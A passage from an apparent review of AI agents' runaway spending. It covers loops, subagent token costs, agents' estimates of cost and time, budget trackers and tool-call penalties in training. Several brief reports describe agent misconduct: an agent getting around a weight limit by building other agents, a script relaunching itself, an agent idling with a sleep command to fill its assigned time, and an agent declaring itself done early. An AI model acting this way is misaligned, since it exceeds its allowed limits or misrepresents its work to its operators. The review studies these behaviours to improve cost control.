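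Other harnesses have a simpler fault, a loop with no limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a tool that scans the source code of agent projects for such loops. It reported 74 potential cases in 6,549 projects, or about one per 90 projects. Most involve unlimited retries, tool calls or conversations between agents. In one, a planner keeps asking the model for a plan until the answer has a format the program can read. In another, an NVIDIA template for a virtual assistant calls the model again if it returns neither a tool call nor usable text. Each failed answer lengthens the history, so each retry costs more than the last. The paper reports faults in code rather than actual bills, and the scanner finds only the patterns it was designed to detect. Still, the rate is fairly low, and a single line setting a maximum would fix most of the cases.

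### Loops in programs that agents write

An agent can also finish its work and leave behind a program that loops. In *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports building a web application with Google AI Studio's Build feature, an agent that writes code from a description. The code called the paid Gemini API in a loop whose exit condition was never met. The user ran the application around 9 June 2026 and received a "very high, unexpected billing amount", which the post doesn't specify. Google's billing support said it couldn't handle the dispute and sent the user to the forum to ask for a refund. The post is one customer's side of the dispute.

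This loop and the accounting agent's both produce a stream of paid requests that nobody wanted. In the accounting agent's loop, a model reads the result of each attempt before making the next, so it has a chance to stop at every step. In the generated application, Gemini answered each request separately and had no part in deciding whether to send another. The agent that wrote the code had finished its job, so the bill is evidence of a programming error and not of how the agent weighs cost. The AI Scientist's self-relaunching script is a similar case.

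The remedies also differ, because reminding an agent about its budget can't stop a program that is already running without it. A limit on repetitions in the code or a hard cap on the account would have worked. The speed of the accounting agent's calls suggests that a similar program may have been running there too. If so, a bug also caused part of that $50,000.

### How subagents multiply the cost

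A subagent can make a task cheaper or much more expensive, depending mainly on how much history it carries. Suppose an agent has a history of 100,000 tokens and needs 100 more steps, each adding 2,000 tokens. It can do all the work itself or divide it among five subagents.

| Arrangement | Input tokens read |
|---|---|
| One agent takes all 100 steps | 20.1 million |
| Five helpers start with empty histories and take 20 steps each | 2.1 million |
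| Five helpers start with a copy of the history and take 20 steps each | 12.1 million |
| Five helpers start with a copy and take 40 steps each, because their work overlaps | 28.2 million |

Helpers that start with empty histories are very cheap because none rereads what the others have done. They may also do worse work, since they know only what their instructions contain. Giving each helper a copy of the history avoids that problem but costs more, because every helper rereads all 100,000 tokens at every step. The advantage over a single agent then disappears if each helper needs about 31 steps instead of 20, which can easily happen when several of them read the same files or redo one another's work.

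Keeping the helpers open afterwards uses more tokens. After 20 steps, a helper with a copied history holds 140,000 tokens and rereads them whenever a message arrives, even if it is only a thank-you. Thirty messages to each of the five helpers would use 21 million tokens, more than the single agent needed for the whole job.

This may be what happened in a run that rulestack reported in November 2026 in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*. A single prompt kept the agent going for 23 hours and used 3.57 billion tokens, about 45 times the 79.8 million that the same agent used in a typical full run. Twenty-two long-lived helpers used 2.34 billion of these tokens, about two thirds, and each averaged 106 million, more than a typical full run. In the typical run, 97% of the tokens came from rereading cached text. If the same share applied here, the cached part alone would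 cost about $1,700 at Claude Opus 5's list prices, though a subscriber might pay much less.

Messages between agents can take up most of a budget even when nothing has obviously gone wrong. SoluTerminal (2026), in *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other*, examined one week in November at a company that runs many coding agents. Turns that began with a message from another agent accounted for 57% of its Claude spending, and turns that a person started for about 20%. The typical message reached an agent with about 500,000 tokens of history, which cost 25 cents to reread at Opus 5's cached price before the agent acted on the message. The company learned this only when it asked its agents to analyse the spending, so the figures come from agents. One of its fixes eliminates the messages agents sent each other to request shared machine capacity, which they now take through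 a software lock. The company says it is too early to measure the effect.

Such spending is hard to spot in a list of requests. *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight* is a first-hand account of a system of four agents that used about 400 million input tokens in roughly 15 hours in May 2026, compared with around 100 million on a normal heavy day. The system made 5,080 requests, or one every 11 seconds, with about 78,000 tokens in each. Neither that rate nor that request size is alarming for a busy coding agent, so an alarm that checked requests one at a time would probably not have gone off.

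A large token count isn't proof of waste either. *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor* (baarse) describes a developer who let Codex reorganize a large body of code and found the result useful. Of the 3.3 billion input tokens, 98.7% came from the cache, leaving 43 million uncached. At GPT-5.5's prices, the run would have cost about $2,000, including output, compared with more than $16,000 without caching. Rulestack's 3.57 billion tokens could therefore reflect a productive day or a very wasteful one, depending on what the helpers produced.

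The number of agents can also multiply if helpers may start helpers of their own. If every agent starts three others, there are 4 agents after one generation, 13 after two and 364 after five. A limit of three helpers per agent doesn't prevent this, and neither does a budget of $5 for each agent, which would allow $1,820 in total. Yudkowsky's agent similarly got around a weight limit by building other agents. A limit on the number of generations works, as does one budget that all the descendants of an agent share. Using fewer helpers is the simplest protection. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) explains when developers should do that and move the work back into the main loop.

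### The $47,000 conversation

The most widely repeated story about agents talking to each other involves a $47,000 bill. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces it to a company, GetOnStack, whose agents researched market data. The system cost $127 a week at first. Then two or more agents got stuck in a conversation that nobody noticed for 11 days, and the total reached $47,000 over four weeks. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, published by Data Party THU and apparently a repost, tells the story in the first person and adds that there were four agents and that the fourth week cost $18,400.

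The retellings disagree on basic facts. PolicyLayer, a vendor, dates the loop to 2024, while *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days* (Carpenter, 2026) dates it to November 2025 and describes a loop of retries rather than conversation. The reported weekly bills of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 add up to $25,658, not $47,000. The missing $21,000 could have come after the fourth week, but then the total took more than four weeks to build up. And if the 11-day loop ended with the fourth week, it began in the third and can't explain why costs rose sevenfold in the second.

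A loop of some kind probably happened, since the story comes from the company that paid the bill. But GetOnStack is developing a platform for running such systems safely, and a story about a frightening bill helps advertise it. The date and the amount are too uncertain to support any argument about how agents spend money.

### How often agents loop and whether they notice

Controlled tests give better evidence on how common looping is, although researchers define it in different ways. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a loop when an agent calls the same tool with the same arguments on at least three turns in a row. It found such loops in 12.4% of one anonymous model's runs. Often the model then gave up, which ends a loop at little expense. Another model tended to keep reusing one plan after it had failed.

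*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses a looser measure, the share of tasks in which an agent makes the same call with the same arguments at least twice. On two sets of questions that require looking up facts, Gemini 3 Flash did so in 30 to 45% of tasks when it planned one step at a time. When it planned further ahead, the figures were 1.9% and 5.9%. The model often repeated a call right after learning that it had failed or returned nothing. Other models showed the same pattern, but less strongly. The model was the same in both conditions, so the way builders organize an agent can greatly affect how often it repeats calls.

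A fair count of loops also has to exclude sensible checking. An agent that checks a build every ten minutes repeats itself, but the build's status may have changed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts an action only from the third time the agent takes it in the same state. The model in that study had picked the right tool in all 200 cases of a standard test, but such a test can't detect looping because each case ends after a single choice.

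These studies measure how often loops start, but the size of the bill depends much more on how soon they end. Suppose an agent in a loop repeats its call with probability q each time. If q is 0.9, the average loop lasts 10 calls, and only about one in 38,000 continues for another 100. If q is 0.99, the average is 100 calls, and more than a third of loops continue for another 100. A loop of thousands of calls therefore requires a q extremely close to 1, or one that rises as the loop goes on. Such a rise is plausible because language models tend to continue patterns in their text, and a long loop fills the history with copies of the same call.

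*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) has a design that could detect such a rise. It takes runs in which an agent repeated a wrong action, freezes them at the third and the sixth repetition, and has a model continue from there. The best response is to acknowledge the repetition and do something else. Changing course without mentioning the repetition counts as incomplete, since the change may be luck. Comparing the third repetition with the sixth would show whether agents get more stuck over time.

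Stronger models seem to escape repetitive loops more often. *SciAgentGym* (2026) examined 6,617 errors that models made while using scientific tools. The strongest models also struggled mid-task but recovered, while weaker ones kept calling similar tools without learning anything new. Training models to use such tools reduced the problem. If that holds generally, loops sustained by the model itself should become rarer, but loops sustained by a harness or a generated program won't, because they don't depend on the model's judgement.

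Reminding an agent to finish when it repeats itself can help. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system that analyses genetic data with an open model, which often repeated a tool call when it should have finished. When the harness detected this, it sent the model a reminder to write its summary. It did so 14 times in six sessions. The loop stopped in 12 of those cases, and in the other two the agent continued until it reached a cap on calls. The researchers also tested the reminder on simulated models, one written to stop when reminded and one to ignore the reminder, but this checks only that the harness works as intended.

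The sample is small, but the harness could end most of these loops by reacting to repeated calls, without measuring cost. The reminder also made the model write its summary, so the result doesn't show whether the model recognized that it had been repeating itself.

A reminder is harder to trigger when an agent changes small details each time. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) has separate detectors for identical calls, recurring sequences of calls and behaviour that is merely similar. The message for similar behaviour says that the agent may be investigating or editing "without enough progress" and suggests a different next step. The wording has to be tentative because an agent that edits a file and runs the tests ten times may be making steady progress.

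### Loops and the four tests

The accounting agent passes one of the tests for Russell's prediction, since it spent money until something outside it stopped the run. It is harder to tell whether the spending helped with the task. Even an agent that wanted only a corrected ledger and put no weight on money would have had a good reason to stop repeating a failed call, because other methods were more likely to work. It could have asked a person, restored the field from a backup, or set the record aside and gone on with the rest. An effective optimizer with unlimited money would have tried these long before its thousandth identical attempt. The endless repetition is therefore evidence against optimization, even though the bill looks like the extreme use of a resource its objective ignores.

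But the agent may not have been repeating the same call. Churchill writes that it tried to "brute-force" a correction, which could mean that it tested thousands of different values for the missing field. In that case, it would have been searching at $3.33 a call without regard to cost, as Russell predicts. The log would settle the question if it shows whether the arguments changed from one call to the next, which studies of looping already measure.

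Polling in goal mode was more clearly useless. The 173 continuations did not make the other agents finish sooner, and the spending would have ended when those agents finished. Subagents fit the prediction better than either kind of loop. An extra helper can catch a mistake or find another approach, so an agent that ignores token use has some reason to start one more and keep it open in case it helps. Whether rulestack's agent had such a reason depends on what it had learned about its own consumption before it started the later helpers.

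## BAGEN: whether agents can estimate their remaining costs

An agent deciding whether to keep a helper open or retry a broken tool needs some idea of the resources the rest of the job will take. In *BAGEN* (short for Budget-Aware Agent), Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate this at every step of their runs.

Lin and colleagues distinguish an agent's internal budget, which covers its own computation, measured in tokens, from its external budget, which covers what its actions use up, such as money, time or storage space. Polling in Codex's goal mode uses up an internal budget, while the DN42 agent's rented machines used up an external one.

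### How the test works

At each step, the agent gives a lower and an upper bound on what it still needs, or answers that it can no longer finish within its budget. Lin and colleagues collect these answers in two phases. In the rollout phase, the agent does the task with no budget in force while they log what each turn uses and whether the task succeeds. In the replay phase, they give the same model the log up to each turn, with a summary of what the agent has used so far, and ask for its estimate. A ten-turn run yields nine estimates, because nothing remains to predict after the last turn. Separating the phases keeps the resources used for estimating out of the totals, but it also means the estimates can't influence the run.

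If an agent needs 1,000 more tokens and predicts 800 to 1,100, the interval contains the true figure and is 300 tokens wide, so the prediction scores 1 − 300/1,000, or 0.7. A prediction of 600 to 950 scores zero because it misses the true figure, and one of 300 to 1,400 scores zero because it is more than 1,000 tokens wide. Answering "impossible" on a run that succeeds also scores zero. A simpler measure, the hit rate, is the share of successful cases in which the interval contains the true figure, whatever its width.

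BAGEN's token counts include only new text, not the rereading of earlier history. Rereading is often the largest part of a real bill, so the agents had an easier quantity to predict than their full cost.

### Four environments and five agents

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets on an eight-by-eight grid, on a budget of 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, it answers questions that take several linked searches, on a budget of 3,500 tokens. In SWE-bench, it fixes real software problems in up to 160 turns.

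The Warehouse task tests external budgets. The agent runs a firm that orders electronics from factories and supplies five retailers for about five months, with limits on total cost, time and warehouse space. Demand follows an American distributor's real sales. Because such a business has no natural pass mark, Lin and colleagues paired each logged run with a cash target and a set of limits, which they chose so that half the runs met them.

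The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved and, after the slash, its hit rate.

| Agent | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse (hit rate only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% / 30.3% | 75.8% / 23.1% | 56.2% / 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% / 22.3% | 71.1% / 36.5% | 51.6% / 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% / 23.2% | 53.9% / 20.7% | 39.1% / 8.8% | 50.2% |
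| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% / 44.3% | 68.0% / 21.4% | 35.2% / 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% / 6.5% | 35.2% / 0.0% | 7.0% / 10.8% | 17.3% |

Even in the best case, Gemini in Warehouse, about half the intervals missed. The models ran with reasoning off or set low, and newer models have since replaced them, so these figures may understate what current agents can do.

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness. Their introduction measures budget awareness by the hit rate, but a later passage measures it by the agent's judgement of whether it will finish. The table's figures give a correlation of about 0.44 between success and hit rate across the 15 cases that have both. Nearly all of that comes from Qwen, which was poor at both the tasks and the estimates. Without Qwen the correlation is roughly zero, so among the four stronger models,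 higher task success did not go with better cost estimates.

### Low estimates and late warnings

All five agents underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it, in all four environments and at every stage of a run. The weaker models were more optimistic. In Warehouse, the agents' estimates of the space they would need were mostly better than extrapolating from their average use so far. For money, extrapolation was often as good.

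Agents also did not recognize when a run would fail. After using 60% of the budget in these runs, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. At the first turn in Warehouse, both Claude models got the same score as an agent that always gives the same answer.

Later estimates were not reliably better than early ones. In Sokoban, Gemini's score for judging whether it would finish was 21.9 points higher over the whole run than on the first turn, while Qwen's score on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower.

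### Using the estimates to stop runs

Lin and colleagues then calculated the effect of stopping each run the first time the agent answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Much of the saving comes from Warehouse, where the researchers set the targets and limits. GPT-5.2 saved 90.9% of the tokens in failed runs there, compared with 19.5% on SWE-bench, but 176 of its 183 false alarms also came from Warehouse. SWE-bench is closer to how people use coding agents. No model raised a false alarm on it at the turns that Lin and colleagues sampled, but the five models together flagged only 44 of 125 failing runs. Stopping when the agent warns of failure looks safe for coding tasks, though most failing runs would continue.

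The 44 flagged runs still help explain overspending. In each, if asked, the model would have said that the run could not finish, but nobody asked during the original run.

### Training models to estimate

To find out whether the skill can be taught, Lin and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a simpler version of Sokoban. Before training, 25.5% of its judgments about whether it could still finish were correct, on a test where finishing was possible in half the cases. Supervised training, in which the model learns from correct answers, raised its accuracy to about 90%.

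Training did less to improve the model's ability to give precise intervals. The hit rate began at 10.5%. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded good intervals gave the best balance of accuracy and width, with a hit rate of 47%, and the middle of the interval was typically off by 28%. Training on much wider intervals raised the hit rate above 90%, but the typical error was then around 170%, too large to plan with. Reinforcement learning alone failed, and in two of the three attempts the model learned to answer "impossible" to everything.

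The transfer tests cast doubt on Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the model could already judge whether it would finish and only needed the right answer format. Models trained on Sokoban or Search-R1 kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when tested on the other task, and their predictions of whether they would finish were right in 41% to 50% of cases. Training seems more likely to have taught each model one task than to have uncovered a general skill. The trained model produced no scorable intervals on SWE-bench, although its hit rate reached 78.5% in Warehouse.

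### Other forecasts of tokens and success

Two other studies of token use found similar errors. Bai and colleagues had eight models inspect each software problem and predict their token use before starting. Every model underestimated its use, especially of input tokens, and the highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task, while GPT-5.2 spent under 6% of the task's cost on its prediction and predicted about as well as most.

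*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' forecasts with those of a small statistical model trained on past runs, which makes no calls to a language model. Before a run started, the two were about equally accurate. On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4, the agent's forecast missed by 152,000 tokens on average and the statistical model's by 144,000. Once the run was under way, the agent's forecast of the remaining tokens missed by 126,000 and the statistical model's by 80,000. When agents gave ranges meant to contain the total 90% of the time, the ranges contained it 52.7% of the time. A harness that keeps records of earlier runs may therefore forecast remaining token use better than the agent itself, and it can act on its forecast without the agent's cooperation.

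Agents misjudge their chances of success as well as their costs. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 hard software problems and asked a second copy of each model to estimate the chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the problems, but the second copy's average estimate was 99% before the work began and 77% after it read the finished solution. If a solution is worth $50, an agent that estimates a 77% chance of success should be willing to pay up to $38.50 for an attempt, although the true chance of 22% justifies only $11.

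Agents' confidence often fell during a run, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. Stopping whenever confidence dropped would have ended many successful runs as well as failing ones.

This seems to conflict with BAGEN, which reports no false alarms on SWE-bench. A likely reason is that BAGEN's agents saw a budget and a count of tokens used, so they could tell when the budget was nearly gone. Their warnings came late, which fits this explanation. If it is right, an agent may notice that it is running out of budget without noticing that its approach isn't working.

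### Judging elapsed time

Tokens leave a trace in the agent's history, but time may not. A command that hangs for two hours adds no more text than one that fails in two seconds, unless the harness records the time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that a model sees neither its own speed nor the time that passes while it writes. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) notes that a model could in theory work out the elapsed time from the number of tokens it has written, if it knew its writing speed.

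In Garikaparthi's tests, GPT-5 typically predicted that a task would take about six times as long as it did, and GPT-4o about four times as long. After the tasks, GPT-5 came closer, estimating 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19, but GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. On multi-step jobs, GPT-4o instead underestimated the time, giving 30 seconds for work that had run for ten minutes.

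Newer agents' estimates are better but still inaccurate. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks in their usual harnesses. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median task took Fable 13 minutes, Astra 10 and Sol 6. Typical forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. Agents therefore tend to overestimate their time and underestimate their tokens. This may be because training text contains many statements about how long people take to do a job but far fewer about how many tokens a model needs.

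After finishing a task, the agents could usually work out how long they had taken, because their transcripts contained timestamps and command durations. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed these clues, Sol's typical error rose from 7% to a factor of 5.4, and the other two were wrong by a factor of about 2.6. Much of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short questions.

In the same study, researchers asked agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and Fable in only 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked about 1.9 times as long, so the time stated in the prompt did little to control it. Astra didn't always spend the whole time working. In 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish the job and then ran a command to sleep.

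Agents can have a clock and still use it poorly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compared agents with people on whether to call a tool again or answer from an earlier result. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a normalized measure of agreement. An agent that ignores how recent a result is can repeat a paid call for information it already has.

### Seeing a cost and caring about it

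These studies support the explanation that a capable agent can give some weight to cost and still spend far too much because it expects to finish soon and cheaply. BAGEN is relevant to two of the four ways a cost can fail to influence an agent: the agent may estimate the cost wrongly, or it may not notice that it isn't making progress.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) comes closest to separating these errors from indifference. Models could accept or decline each of nine programming contracts in turn, earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure. The contracts were chosen so that a model could complete half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, but its decisions were roughly rational given its own estimates. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began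 declining about half the contracts, and its profits rose.

However, the instructions in that experiment assigned a monetary cost to failure, so the result doesn't show how the models would treat a cost that nobody had mentioned. BAGEN can't show this either, because its agents estimated costs in replays where nothing depended on their estimates. An agent could predict its bill to the dollar and still do nothing to limit it, much as the DN42 agent left its machines idling after pointing out that they cost money.

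Agents can manage a budget badly even when they have accurate figures for what they have spent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model usage to write a research paper. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could check their spending and the clock at any time, and did so often. Both left more than half the money unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money testing hypotheses and kept only a few hundred dollars for writing. With one run of each kind on each question, the study can't show how common either pattern is.

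## Experiments that put a budget or a price in front of agents

The two Claude agents that left more than half of their $3,000 unspent could check their spending at any time, but nobody knows what they would have done without the figures. Controlled experiments can answer such questions by running the same tasks with and without a visible budget, or by training a model with and without a charge for each tool call. If the charge cuts spending and the visible budget does not, a missing price explains overspending better than a missing budget figure does.

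### Showing an agent what it has left

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested a small addition to the harness called Budget Tracker. Their agents answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a separate limit on each kind of call. At the start, the tracker advises the agent on how to act at four levels of remaining budget. With at least 70% left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once. Between 10% and 30%, it should send one focused query and open at most one page. Below 10%, it should avoid the tool that has nearly run out and answer "None" if it is still unsure. After every tool result, the harness adds the number of calls used and left. The comparison agent has the same tools and limits but gets none of this text.

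With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy for all three models on all three question sets, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Several gains are no bigger than the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues also compared different limits with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The last column is their cost per question divided by the share of right answers.

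| Agent and limit per tool | Right answers | Searches | Cost per question | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker, 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Without tracker, 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Without tracker, 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With tracker, 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasize a comparison between agents with different limits, in which the agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 did as well as the agent without it and a limit of 100, at 31% lower cost. At the same limit of 10, the agent with the tracker spent 31% more. Over 100 questions, it spent an extra $1.60 and got 2.5 more answers right, which is 64 cents for each additional right answer. The tracker is therefore worth having if a right answer is worth more than 64 cents. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 without the tracker costs about $14 for each additional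 right answer.

The tracker also doesn't count tokens, which made up about 85% of the cost. The calls, at a tenth of a cent each, made up the rest.

Allowed 100 searches, the agent without the tracker made 14 on average and never reached the limit, contrary to what Russell's prediction would suggest for a free resource that helps. Liu and colleagues found that it stopped when it judged that it had an answer or was stuck. They also built a fuller system, BATS, which checks each proposed answer and starts again while calls remain, so the designers, not the model, arranged for the agent to use up its allowance. BATS made 87 searches per question and got 24.6% right, at about $1.10 per question, or roughly $8 for each additional right answer.

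The tracker helped most with coding. Liu and colleagues allowed Gemini 3 Flash up to 50 commands for each of 500 software problems. It solved 36.8% of them without the tracker and 55.4% with the tracker, using about 46 commands and 19 cents per problem either way. Without a count of its commands, the agent probably often ran out partway through a repair. At a limit of 70, the gain shrank to 7 percentage points, and the agent with the tracker again spent slightly more.

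### Telling an agent against stopping it

Any extra text can change a model's behavior, so the gain may not have come from the budget figures. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with a placebo in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*. Their agents repaired short Python programs, and after each failed attempt the harness reported how many hidden tests had passed. In the main experiment, the open coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B worked on each of 136 programs four times under each of five conditions. The budget was 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts. One sentence gave the model this figure, while the placebo sentence said only that the task belonged to a batch of program-repair evaluations.

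| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced, no sentence | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

When the harness stated the budget but didn't enforce it, the model used six times the stated amount on average, only 8% less than with no budget. In 121 of these 544 runs, it continued until it reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens. These overruns may not show disregard for the budget, because the model had no good way to stop. The harness asked for another program after every failure, and it ended an unsuccessful run only when the model reached a limit on turns, time or tokens, or had given three replies without code.

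Stating the budget did not help under an enforced cap either. The model's repair rate was 2.8 points lower than with the placebo, which could be chance. With a cap of one attempt, it was 4.2 points lower. A countdown after every turn did no better than a neutral line of text. The placebo raised the repair rate by 7.2 points over silence, so researchers who compared the stated budget only with silence would have credited the budget with a gain of 4.4 points.

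This makes the small gains on Liu and colleagues' search questions doubtful, since that experiment had no placebo. The gain of 18.6 points on coding is too large to dismiss in the same way, though the advice may have mattered as much as the numbers. The two experiments also leave agents different amounts of room to plan. An agent with 50 commands can save some for testing its repair, while an agent with two attempts has almost nothing to allocate.

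Enforcing the cap reduced the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179, about a twelfth as many, but it also led to 20 fewer repairs per 100 runs. The cap saved about 47,000 tokens for each repair lost. At $5 per million tokens, that is 24 cents, which most people would gladly pay for a working program, so a cap can be too tight even when it greatly lowers the average number of tokens per repair.

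### Making prices part of the task

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, gave every action a price in abstract units. Searching local documents costs 18, reading one costs 22, a broader web search costs 70, a "deep research" agent costs 260 and asking a person costs 520. Each of the 304 tasks has a budget B. If an agent spends C in total, its utility is

- R − λC for a correct answer within the budget,
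- −λC for a wrong answer within the budget,
- minus infinity if C is greater than B,

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight on cost. Some tasks require an expensive tool or a stronger model, and others have an answer that a cheap search will find. In ten tasks the question rests on a false premise, and the agent should gather evidence and then decline to answer.

In the scripted track, one of the benchmark's three, four simple programs with access to the answers check that the tasks are fair. One always takes the cheap route, two always pay for expensive help, and one plans by the budget. The two that always pay succeed on 76% and 73% of all tasks, but on only 12% and 0% of the tasks in the groups designed to reward saving. A program with a fixed habit therefore can't do well on both kinds of task.

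The other two tracks test seven agents. Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro call the priced tools directly. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 or Haiku, and Codex with GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4-mini, work in folders of files. Wu and colleagues couldn't recover the priced actions that these four took, so they estimated effort afterwards from running time and file changes. Evidence about cost therefore comes only from the first three agents, which completed between 3.9% and 24.0% of the tasks correctly and within budget.

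The most useful experiment raises the budget from below the cost of the necessary research to above it. In Wu and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4, 115 questions required deep research, and the whole route to an answer cost about 322 units. With budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units, the agent bought deep research on 0, 1 and 3 of these questions, respectively. In most runs it called no tools.

They also tested all three agents on 72 questions that a cheap search can answer. The table shows the average amount spent.

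| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 |

At the lowest budget, Sonnet and Gemini overspent on average, although every action had a price and they were free to stop. That budget is easy to exceed, since one web search and one document come to 92 units. All three agents also spent more when the budget rose, even though the questions were the same. They seem to have treated the budget partly as a suggestion of how much to spend.

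Only Gemini's choice of tool changed much with the budget. It bought deep research on 1 question at each of the two lower budgets and on 14 at the highest, and none of these questions needed it. Sonnet did so once and GPT-5.4 never did. Each agent ran only once per question at each budget, and newer models may respond better.

### Letting the harness ration the search

A harness can also do the budgeting itself. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, treat the remaining budget as part of the state of the problem. At step t the state contains everything the agent has read and done, and the budget is a pair of numbers,

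b(t) = (tool calls left, output tokens left).

After an action a with cost C(a), the budget becomes b(t+1) = b(t) − C(a). The agent tries to find the right answer before either number reaches zero.

The agent builds a tree whose branches are different lines of research, and the model gives each branch a value V for how close it seems to an answer. The harness picks the next branch at random with probability proportional to V^(1/r), where r is the fraction of the budget left for the scarcer of the two resources. The search therefore starts broad and narrows as the budget runs out. If two branches have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the harness picks the higher-valued one two thirds of the time with the full budget, 80% of the time with half left, and 99.9% of the time with a tenth left.

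Li and colleagues compared this tree search with running independent attempts and taking a majority vote. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on four sets of research questions, the tree search answered 33.8% correctly with 5 tool calls, while the independent attempts needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. With 10 calls, a tree search that ignored the remaining budget when choosing branches scored 30.9%, and adding the budget rule raised the score to 38.8%.

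The saving in money is probably less than fourfold, because the token budget counts only the tokens the model writes, and the model also has to read each branch to score it. The result doesn't depend on whether the model takes cost into account, since the harness does the arithmetic.

This formulation caps spending but puts no price on it, so the search generally continues until the budget is gone, even after it has found an answer. In the earlier $100 task, an agent built this way with a $50 cap would spend all $50, although the best amount to spend was $23.

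### Charging for tool calls during training

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high reward. If the reward counts only right answers, an extra search does not lower it. *LightSearcher* (2025) attributes excessive searching to this kind of training. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a set of questions that take several tools to answer. The model they used as a judge classified 68% of all tool calls as unnecessary.

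*OTC* (2025) describes a reward based on both correctness and the number of tool calls. In its experiments, this reward cut calls by up to 73.1% with comparable accuracy. However, *AdaTIR* (2026) reports a 14.2% drop in accuracy under OTC in one comparison. AdaTIR's own penalty for tool calls depends on how hard the problem is. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it cut calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy by 6.6 points.

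The effect of a penalty on tool calls depends on how it is applied. *Translate-R1* (2026), which trains a model to use a translation tool, points out that a flat penalty discourages calls equally for languages where the model needs the tool and those where it doesn't. *LightSearcher* penalizes extra calls only on questions the model can answer from memory. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether.

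Ye and colleagues saw exactly this when they applied OTC's reward to a model with 27 billion parameters. Partway through training, its calls fell to 0.01 per question. They trace such a collapse to two causes. A run can earn credit for saving calls even if it gathers no evidence, and once all the runs in a group make the same number of calls, the training method can no longer tell which number is better. Ye and colleagues also criticize OTC's standard, which is the shortest correct run in each group and therefore tightens as the model's runs get shorter. Their own method sets a reference number of calls for each task before training. When a run gathers the needed evidence, repeats no calls and answers correctly, its reward at the middle setting is

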